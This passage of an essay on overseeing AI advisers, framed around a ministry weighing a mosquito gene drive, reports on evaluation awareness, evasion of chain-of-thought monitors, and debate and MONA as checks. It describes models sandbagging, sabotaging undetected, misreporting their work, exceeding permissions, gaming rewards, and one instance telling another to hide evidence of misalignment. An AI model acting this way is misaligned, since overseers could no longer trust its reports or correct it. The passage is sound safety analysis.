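METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. A track record has the same weakness if nobody looks at how the system got its results. For example, an AI that advised a hospital to turn away its sickest patients could improve the hospital's survival rate every year.

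There are also few tests of the most difficult tasks. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Even if an AI succeeded at all five, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 45%, using the exact calculation because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few tasks.

A developer can make its tests more like real use. In a post about the safety of long-running models, OpenAI recommends that tests match the kinds of task a system will do after release and how long those tasks take. After incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of one new model, the company built tests from the failures it had seen. Models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that test results can predict behavior in real work, but OpenAI needed failures to build the tests from. Nobody has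 a collection of failed attempts to remove a mosquito species, and the ministry doesn't want its own attempt to fail.

The bound also leaves out how bad each failure is. If a failure loses one unit, a 1% failure rate means an average loss of 0.01 units per recommendation. If a failure loses 2,000 units, the same rate means an average loss of 20 units. To get the bound on the average loss below one unit in that case, the ministry would need about 6,000 successes without a failure, all in cases like the gene drive. Higher stakes can also change how a system behaves. A system with hidden aims would gain little by revealing them in a delivery schedule for bed nets, and might gain a lot by waiting for a plan that nobody can reverse.

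### When the system recognises a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence about how it will behave in use. Suppose it passes 300 tests but recognises 80% of them. Then only 60 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. The ministry can't make even this correction unless it knows which tests the system recognised.

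Current systems can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe ranked a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it.

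The ability can also develop without anyone training for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a part of the training of OpenAI's model o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The model's rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant overall change, so greater awareness didn't make it look better behaved.

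One of their tests shows how hard a good result can be to interpret. The model records measurements that exceed a required limit, and its instructions strongly push it towards a goal it could reach by falsifying the log. At the end of capabilities training, it took misaligned actions 95.2% of the time, and in 54.9% of samples it reasoned about how somebody might monitor or grade it. In the released model, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. They were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

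### Whether awareness makes systems look better or worse

AI systems may behave better in tests than in real use, and there is some evidence that they do. In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

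Older models can respond to such cues too. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. On average, the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers.

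A study of OpenAI's models found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

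The models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which meant ignoring the text they were given. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

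Knecht and colleagues (2026), according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models which say they are in a test behave much as they would otherwise. But this covers only the awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic also suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being in a test. According to a passage from Anthropic's report that Igor Ivanov quotes, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though the model still showed less of it than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, normally does.

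A test score might therefore be too favourable, too harsh or about right, depending on the model and on what it thinks the test is for. This is worse than a known bias, which the ministry could subtract. Developers don't always publish what an overseer would need to estimate the bias. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested affected a concrete choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

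### Reading the system's reasoning

An overseer can read a system's reasoning as well as score its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they respond, and developers use other AI systems to search it for signs of bad intentions. This is most useful when the model writes down what it is really doing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable. Compared with Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model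 to evade monitoring. But Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in a secret code.

A loss of this kind can reverse a decision. Suppose the ministry's 5-unit check consists of reading the system's reasoning. The check made the release worthwhile when it caught half of all misaligned systems. If a newer system hides its reasoning well enough that the check catches only 20%, the release is worth 80.75 − 80 − 5 = −4.25, and the ministry should refuse, even though the plan is the same and the newer system may be no more likely to be misaligned than the old one.

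Developers can also monitor what a system does. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than Sol was. That helps with an agent that runs programs or moves money, because its actions may reveal sabotage. It helps less with an adviser, whose only action may be to give a recommendation that looks the same whether the motive is good or bad.

METR was reassured that Sol's faults were so visible, because a developer that could find and report cheating would probably also notice something worse. METR partly credits this visibility to OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their chains of thought, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. An overseer could therefore have good reason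 to prefer a system with a few known faults to one with a spotless record that its developer can't explain.

### What a failed test shows

Tests can still keep a bad system from being released, even if passing them proves little. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says the model reportedly showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

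A failure of this kind is stronger evidence than a pass. Honest and scheming systems both have reasons to pass an alignment test, but a scheming system has little reason to fail one on purpose. The study of OpenAI's models shows that a system can fail because it misunderstood the test, so a failure doesn't prove bad intentions, but it gives the overseer something specific to investigate. Failing to report accurately is especially serious for an adviser because the overseer sees the plan only through its reports.

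A pass by a later version is harder to interpret. Suppose retraining a failed system has a 70% chance of curing the fault and a 30% chance of only teaching the system to hide it. If the system would pass the test either way, a pass still leaves a 30% chance that the fault is there. To tell which had happened, the developer would need a test that it hadn't used in the retraining and that the system couldn't pass by hiding the fault.

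OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a step backwards if the model is better at recognising the tests. That seems right if recognising a test tends to improve the score, which it doesn't always do.

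### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers train AI systems largely on tasks with answers that a program or a person can check, such as math problems and software. They hope the skill and honesty learned this way will carry over to questions that nobody can check. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a much weaker model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually did better than the weaker model. When the researchers also encouraged it to rely on its own answers, it often performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

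So a student can outperform its teacher, probably because the labels bring out abilities it already has. But the researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how much GPT-4 had improved. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks. Nobody has written a correct account of what happens to an ecosystem after a mosquito species disappears, so the ministry's system can't have learned from one.

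Skill at the checkable part of a job doesn't guarantee skill at the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. This is early evidence from only two case studies, and better agents may do better, but it suggests that a system can write working programs and still judge poorly what would answer a research question. In the ministry's case, building the population model is engineering, but deciding which animals it should include takes judgement.

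Li and colleagues mention a related finding from machine learning, that predictors can perform equally well on test data drawn from the same source as their training data but behave differently from one another under stress tests that imitate real use.

### Can people train a system to judge better than they do?

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed handing over the hardest safety research to AI systems, which would build and check their own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. He used the example of the Open Philanthropy foundation, whose median forecast in 2020 was that very advanced AI would arrive in about 2050. In his example, the foundation wants an AI that would tell it if this forecast was groundless, but can train the AI only on its own material. Whenever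 the foundation holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thinks, so an AI trained on their judgements would learn to be reassuring.

Clymer agreed that training a system to say what its judges want to hear would fail. He suggested that developers instead move in small steps, first building an AI that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work. Many copies of it would then build and test an imitation of the same expert doing six months of work, and so on. Seven doublings would turn three months into 32 years. No system would have to judge one far beyond it. Clymer thought the main remaining danger would be an imitation that only pretended to be faithful.

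He later explained that this was an illustration and not the process he expected. His broader claim was that people can train an AI to imitate how good thinkers improve their views, rather than the views those thinkers hold now. An overseer could check whether a system revises its conclusions sensibly given new evidence. For instance, the ministry could give the system early data from an old epidemic, then add the later data and see how its forecast changes. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since judges who like a reassuring conclusion may still notice when a writer ignores evidence against it. But judges who are bad at changing their own minds may also reward the wrong habits.

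Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an AI to imitate a person of his ability without the AI becoming dangerous. Another critic asked what developers would do when they caught a system scheming. If they trained it to stop, they might only make it better at hiding, and they usually wouldn't know whether it had stopped or was hiding. One proposed solution is to use the scheming detector only to decide whether to keep a finished model, not to train it. If the model fails, the developers start again with a different training method. This gives models less opportunity to learn to fool the detector, but a developer who tries enough methods may still get a model that fools it by chance.

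Critics also doubted the small steps themselves. Some work can't be divided among many people, so ten experts with three months each may be unable to judge what one expert could understand in six months. Systems that are each safe may not be safe as a group. A system can also fail at a new task without scheming. One critic compared this to a genuinely kind and well-behaved musician who takes charge of the economy and ruins it because running an economy takes other skills.

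Small risks can also add up. If each of the seven handovers has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and nothing corrects it, the chance that something goes wrong is about 13%. Keeping the total below the 4.1% that the ministry can tolerate would require a failure rate below about 0.6% per handover. Showing this would take about 500 trial handovers without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule.

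Clymer replies that the errors needn't add up if each generation finds and repairs them. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. A bound from Li and colleagues shows how much depends on the repairs. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each at least 95% likely to be correct if the earlier ones were, and a check after every 13 steps. If each check repairs an existing error at least 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If the checks repair only half of the errors, the bound rises to 89%. Clymer's plan therefore depends on each generation being good at noticing when the next one has gone wrong, even when the next one is trying to hide it.

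### Agreement among several AIs

The ministry could ask three AI systems about the gene drive instead of one. If each has a 5% chance of being misaligned and the risks are independent, the probability that all three are misaligned is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That would easily meet the action threshold.

But suppose four of the five percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a training method that all three developers use. All three systems are then misaligned together at least 4% of the time, which is 320 times as often as if they failed independently. If we assume that the systems would disagree when only one or two are misaligned, three recommendations in favour of the drive rule out those cases. The probability that all three are misaligned is then about 4.12%, just above the ministry's limit of about 4.08%, so the ministry should still refuse. Adding a hundred more systems with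 the same shared cause would not get the risk below 4%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when from different developers. If this continues, agreement among the best systems will be weaker evidence than their number suggests. These are errors of knowledge, though, so they don't show how often models would share misaligned aims.

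Systems might also cooperate with each other. In one incident that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A ministry that consults several copies of one system should count their answers as little more than one opinion. It would learn more from systems with different training data and developers, and it should ask each one separately so that none can see the others' answers. It could also ask systems to argue against each other, but someone would have to judge the argument.

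Disagreement between AI systems can be more useful than agreement. If two systems predict that the bats will find other food and a third predicts that they will starve, the ministry knows that at least one system is wrong and which question to investigate. If all three agree, they may all have relied on the same old survey of what the bats eat. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a good case and a bad case would leave exactly the same record, adding more monitors that read only that record can't tell them apart. A fourth AI with the same survey may therefore add less than a biologist who spends a season on the island studying the bats' diet.

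## Can the overseer check the argument when the answer cannot be checked?

Nobody can test in advance what happens to an ecosystem after a mosquito species disappears, but the ministry can ask the system for its argument and look for mistakes. This helps only if checking an argument takes less skill than producing one, which is often true. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with a pencil, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

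### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. It also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

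If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows even if a scheming system wrote the proof. The reader only has to trust the checking program, which is the same for every proof and can be examined by other people.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. To check results without a Lean version, readers depend on human experts, who are slow and scarce. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

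Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a health ministry wants proof that its stock of bed nets will never run out, and a programmer writes this as "stock minus demand is never below zero". If the programmer declares both quantities as natural numbers, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. The statement is then true however large the demand is, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Reading one line is much easier than reading a hundred pages of proof, but the reader has to know both Lean and the subject.

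### Why the gene drive has no such proof

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The ministry could get a Lean proof that the drive will reach nearly every mosquito in a particular population model if 95% of a carrier's offspring inherit it. But Lean can't show that real mosquitoes mate the way they do in the model, or that the bats will find something else to eat. Nor could the ministry get a proof that the ecosystem will stay healthy, because nobody has a formal definition of a healthy ecosystem.

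A formal proof would still save the ministry's experts some work, because they could skip the mathematics and concentrate on the premises. But they can't judge the premises about the gene drive.

### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to check arguments that nobody can formalise. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. Developers would reward the winners of many debates and could later ask for an answer without holding a debate. An overseer could also hold a debate about a single recommendation.

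Suppose Alice and Bob are two AIs debating the gene drive. Alice recommends the release, and Bob objects that the bats will starve. Alice cites a survey that found this mosquito makes up only 2% of the bats' diet. Bob says the surveyors worked only in the dry season, when there are few mosquitoes. The minister can't assess the ecology, but she can look up the dates of the survey. If Bob is right about the dates and Alice has no answer, Alice loses. She can't switch to a different argument for the release, because under the rules that counts as admitting defeat.

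The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments will have to show whether this holds for any particular kind of question.

### How a short debate can settle a long argument

If every claim in an argument rests on ten others, there are 100,000 claims five levels down. The debaters discuss only one claim on each level. If Bob can always find the weakest claim and still loses, his defeat is evidence for all the claims they didn't discuss.

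Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000. She must also say how many there are up to 500,000, which is 41,538, and this leaves 36,960 for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob cannot point to a false count.

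The same idea gives a general theorem. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can directly answer questions in the class P, where the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one AI proposing solutions, the judge can settle questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. With two AIs debating, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which limits a computer's memory but allows it an enormous amount of time. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in many board games. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to read very little of the debate, because the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

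The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes, and that the judge makes no mistake about the last small question. It also applies only to problems that split exactly into parts, as counting does. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

Perfect play doesn't guarantee a useful debate either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats competitive debate as cheap talk, like the flood engineer's advice to the council. If the judge ignores both debaters, neither gains by saying anything informative, so the judge is right to ignore them. Debate therefore has at least one equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, though experiments have also produced informative debates.

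### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knows which half is wrong, but real debaters may not. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others tested debate on physics questions with human debaters. They reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

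*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that she is wrong, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for at least one range. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and encryption systems rely on how hard that is.

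Suppose an argument about mosquito ecology has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. If Bob picks a step at random for the judge to check, he has a 1% chance of exposing the mistake. A sound argument would pass every time and this one passes 99% of the time, so the judge learns almost nothing when an argument passes. For a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 95 steps, and the debate would save hardly any work.

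### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by letting Bob be unsure where the mistake is. In their prover-estimator protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong. The debate continues with the claim she picked, and a human judges the last one.

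In the ecology example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. She doesn't know where the mistake is either, so her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and she no longer benefits from making an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

This creates a problem for honest arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false, and therefore that the conclusion is false, while still giving each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice gains only 0.01 by correcting him, so he can deny a true conclusion with very little penalty.

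Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρε. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100. They contrast it with a conclusion drawn from many studies. If 200 studies out of 300 find that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least 50 of the 200 are wrong. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to give each of those 200 studies a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4 and Alice can gain 0.25 by correcting him.

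An honest Alice can provably win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. A dishonest Alice loses on average to a Bob who uses a comparable amount of computation, whether or not her argument is stable. So the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

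The guarantee holds on average over many questions, which is a major limitation for a ministry that may release only one gene drive. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims he has to judge at once, so Alice must break each claim into only a few parts. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. The ministry could at least ask its system for a case that would survive several mistakes, such as twenty independent observations of what bats eat, instead of a chain of twenty deductions.

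### How well judges do in experiments

Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and each argued for a different digit by revealing three pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw only those six. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but one of them was arguing for the wrong digit. Debate made the judge much more accurate, partly because the program arguing for the wrong digit had to commit to one digit at the start. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%.

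In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language. Two AI debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge had not read the story. The debates made both human and AI judges more accurate. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and keeping the most convincing one, also helped judges choose the correct answer.

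More recent results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. People's judgments improved after debates but were still wrong about 42% of the time, and the AI judges had mixed results.

| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
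| Program that saw six pixels (2018) | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| People who had not read the story (2024) | 60% | 88% |
| AI models that had not read the story (2024) | 48% | 76% |
| People (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (2026) | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2026) | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The 2026 paper also reports that people's accuracy on related topics they had not seen debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value is 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real improvement.

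The difference between the human results could determine whether the ministry should hold a debate. Suppose it uses a debate as its 5-unit check, and the judge is right equally often about aligned and misaligned systems. At 88% accuracy, checking and then deciding is worth 0.88 × 80.75 − 0.12 × 100 − 5, or about 54. At 57.6% accuracy, it is worth about −0.9, so the ministry would do better to refuse without a debate. The break-even accuracy is about 58%. None of these experiments involved an argument as hard as the one about the gene drive, so the ministry can't assume that its judges would reach even 58%.

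Using AI judges instead of people might help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 on people who already had strong opinions, and on AI models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After the debates, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. But a ministry that used an AI judge would have to know whether it could trust that judge.

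### When the adviser argues better than any human

An overseer without a second AI may simply ask whether the system's case is convincing, but AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

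Persuading people doesn't necessarily mislead them, since the charity may deserve the money. But being persuaded is evidence for a claim only if people are persuaded of true claims more often than false ones. Suppose the minister thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and that human advisers can convince her of 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If they convince her, the plan has a 75% chance of being good. If an AI can convince her of 98% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, the chance is only about 52%, so she has learned almost nothing, though she may feel more certain than before.

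In a debate, the other side may be just as persuasive, which could explain why more persuasive debaters helped Khan's judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that AI models argued most persuasively for positions they held. If the models' beliefs are usually right, this gives the debater arguing for the true answer an advantage, but it doesn't protect an overseer from a mistake both debaters believe.

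The minister should therefore pay less attention to how convinced she feels and more to whether the argument contains something she can check, such as the dates of the bat survey.

### Plans that look better than they are

An AI can also deceive a judge without arguing, by choosing a plan because it looks good. In 2014 the philosopher Stuart Armstrong called this the problem of siren worlds. He imagined people asking an AI to search possible futures for one they would like. They can inspect only some features of each future, so a future can look wonderful but be terrible in ways they don't see. A powerful search for the most attractive future may pick one like this.

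Suppose an AI considers a billion plans for ending malaria, and the ministry would score each out of 100. A million are good and score 90, ten are disastrous and score 99, and the rest score below 50. If the AI examines plans in a random order and stops at the first that scores over 85, it will pick a disastrous one about once in 100,000 searches. If it looks for the highest score, it will pick a disastrous one every time. The ministry's scoring is equally accurate in both cases, but the more thorough search finds the ministry's mistakes.

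The optimizer's curse can come from random errors alone. A siren world can be worse because a misaligned system can design a plan around what the judge fails to notice. For example, if the system knows the ministry always asks about birds and fish but never about soil, it can choose a plan whose damage is all in the soil.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when an AI judge scored a model's answers during training without hearing from a critic, the model learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Debate reduced this kind of cheating. In one test with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without the reply.

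Armstrong suggested searching less and accepting a plan that is good enough. That works in the example because good plans greatly outnumber disastrous ones among those that pass. It doesn't work if the system is misaligned and designs its plan to pass. A critic that searches for flaws as hard as the first system searches for plans could help with both problems, but only if it can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. A formal proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this weakness, because the proofs it accepts are valid however many the AI tries, unless Lean itself has a fault. The AI could still exploit a badly written theorem statement.

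### Can people check anything powerful enough to matter?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky went further and argued that a superhuman AI can't produce anything that is both simple enough for people to check before they use it and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that would kill humanity. A plan that powerful would have to work through a world that people understand poorly, so they couldn't tell from reading it what it would do. If people could foresee all its effects, he thought, it wouldn't be powerful enough.

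The mathematics manuscripts are a partial reply, since a computer may be able to easily check a proof that no human could find. But Yudkowsky could answer that proving a theorem doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Christiano replied in 2022 that there need not be a single decisive act, because AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and clear demonstrations of the risks. He also thought research was usually much easier to evaluate than to produce. That claim is convincing where experiments soon expose a false result, but less so for research on whether an AI is scheming, because a false reassurance may not be exposed until it is too late.

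Yudkowsky's claim covers every possible output of an AI, and he doesn't prove it. Most overseers also need much less than he asks for. A hospital, for example, needs only a treatment whose benefits it can measure, not a plan that saves the world. But his reasoning applies quite well to the full release of the gene drive, which would be both valuable and hard to check because it would change a whole ecosystem.

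### Approving only steps whose merit the overseer can foresee

If the ministry can't check a long plan, it could accept only steps whose point it can see in advance. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method based on this idea, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

Developers often train an AI by giving each action credit for the rewards that come later. This can teach it to prepare a trick several steps ahead. Suppose an AI recommends that the ministry hire a new contractor to count mosquitoes. Hiring the contractor costs 1 unit now, but a year later the contractor's counts are too low, which makes the AI's malaria programme look 20 units better than it is. Ordinary training scores the recommendation 20 − 1 = 19, so the AI learns to make more recommendations like it.

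Under MONA, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for how useful an overseer expects it to be in the long run. The overseer gives this approval without waiting for the results. If the ministry sees no benefit in changing contractors, the recommendation scores −1, whatever happens a year later. The AI is myopic because its training ignores later rewards, but the overseer's approval takes the long run into account, so the AI can still learn to take steps that help later for reasons the overseer understands.

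Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary training taught an AI to cheat. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. It learned to write tests that were too easy. In the second, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries. The reward favoured decisions that depended on nationality, which the summaries were supposed to leave out, and the model learned to hide it in them. In the third, a simple simulated world, an agent was rewarded for pushing boxes into a hole. Its designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera would stop the agent after the first. The agent learned to block the camera with one box and push in others. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings without anyone having to detect it.

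The method also rules out good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. In one of its 2016 wins against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. An AI that learned only from those commentators' approval would probably not have played it.

The ministry could follow a similar rule when it decides which recommendations to accept. It could approve the cage experiments, a study of the bats' diet and perhaps a pilot on the island, but not the full release. Suppose bed nets and drugs, whose benefits its staff can foresee, would be worth 30 units. If the system is aligned, the full release is worth 85, so the ministry gives up 55 by following the rule. But if *a* is the probability that the system is aligned, the release is better on average only when 85*a* − 2,000(1 − *a*) is greater than 30, which requires *a* to be above about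 0.974.

MONA doesn't stop an AI from learning a trick that fits into a single step, and its results depend on the quality of the overseer's approval. A rule for accepting recommendations also doesn't remove aims a system already has. A scheming system could propose a new laboratory, then a mosquito farm, then a fleet of boats, and give the ministry a good reason for each. Once the ministry had approved all three, the system would have most of what it needs to release the drive.

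## How well do people decide when to accept AI advice?

A ministry that approves only the steps it understands still depends on its approvers' judgement. Researchers call accepting an AI's good advice and rejecting its bad advice "appropriate reliance". People can fail at this through automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice too readily and discounting evidence against it, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice too readily because it comes from a machine.

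A person's overall accuracy doesn't show how well they decide when to accept advice. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. A doctor who accepts them all makes the right decision 90% of the time. So does a more selective doctor who rejects 50 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones. But if accepting a good recommendation gains one unit and accepting a bad one loses ten, the first doctor loses 100 units and the selective doctor gains 350. The hospital therefore needs to know both the share of good advice that its doctors accept and the share of bad advice that they reject.

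### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23).

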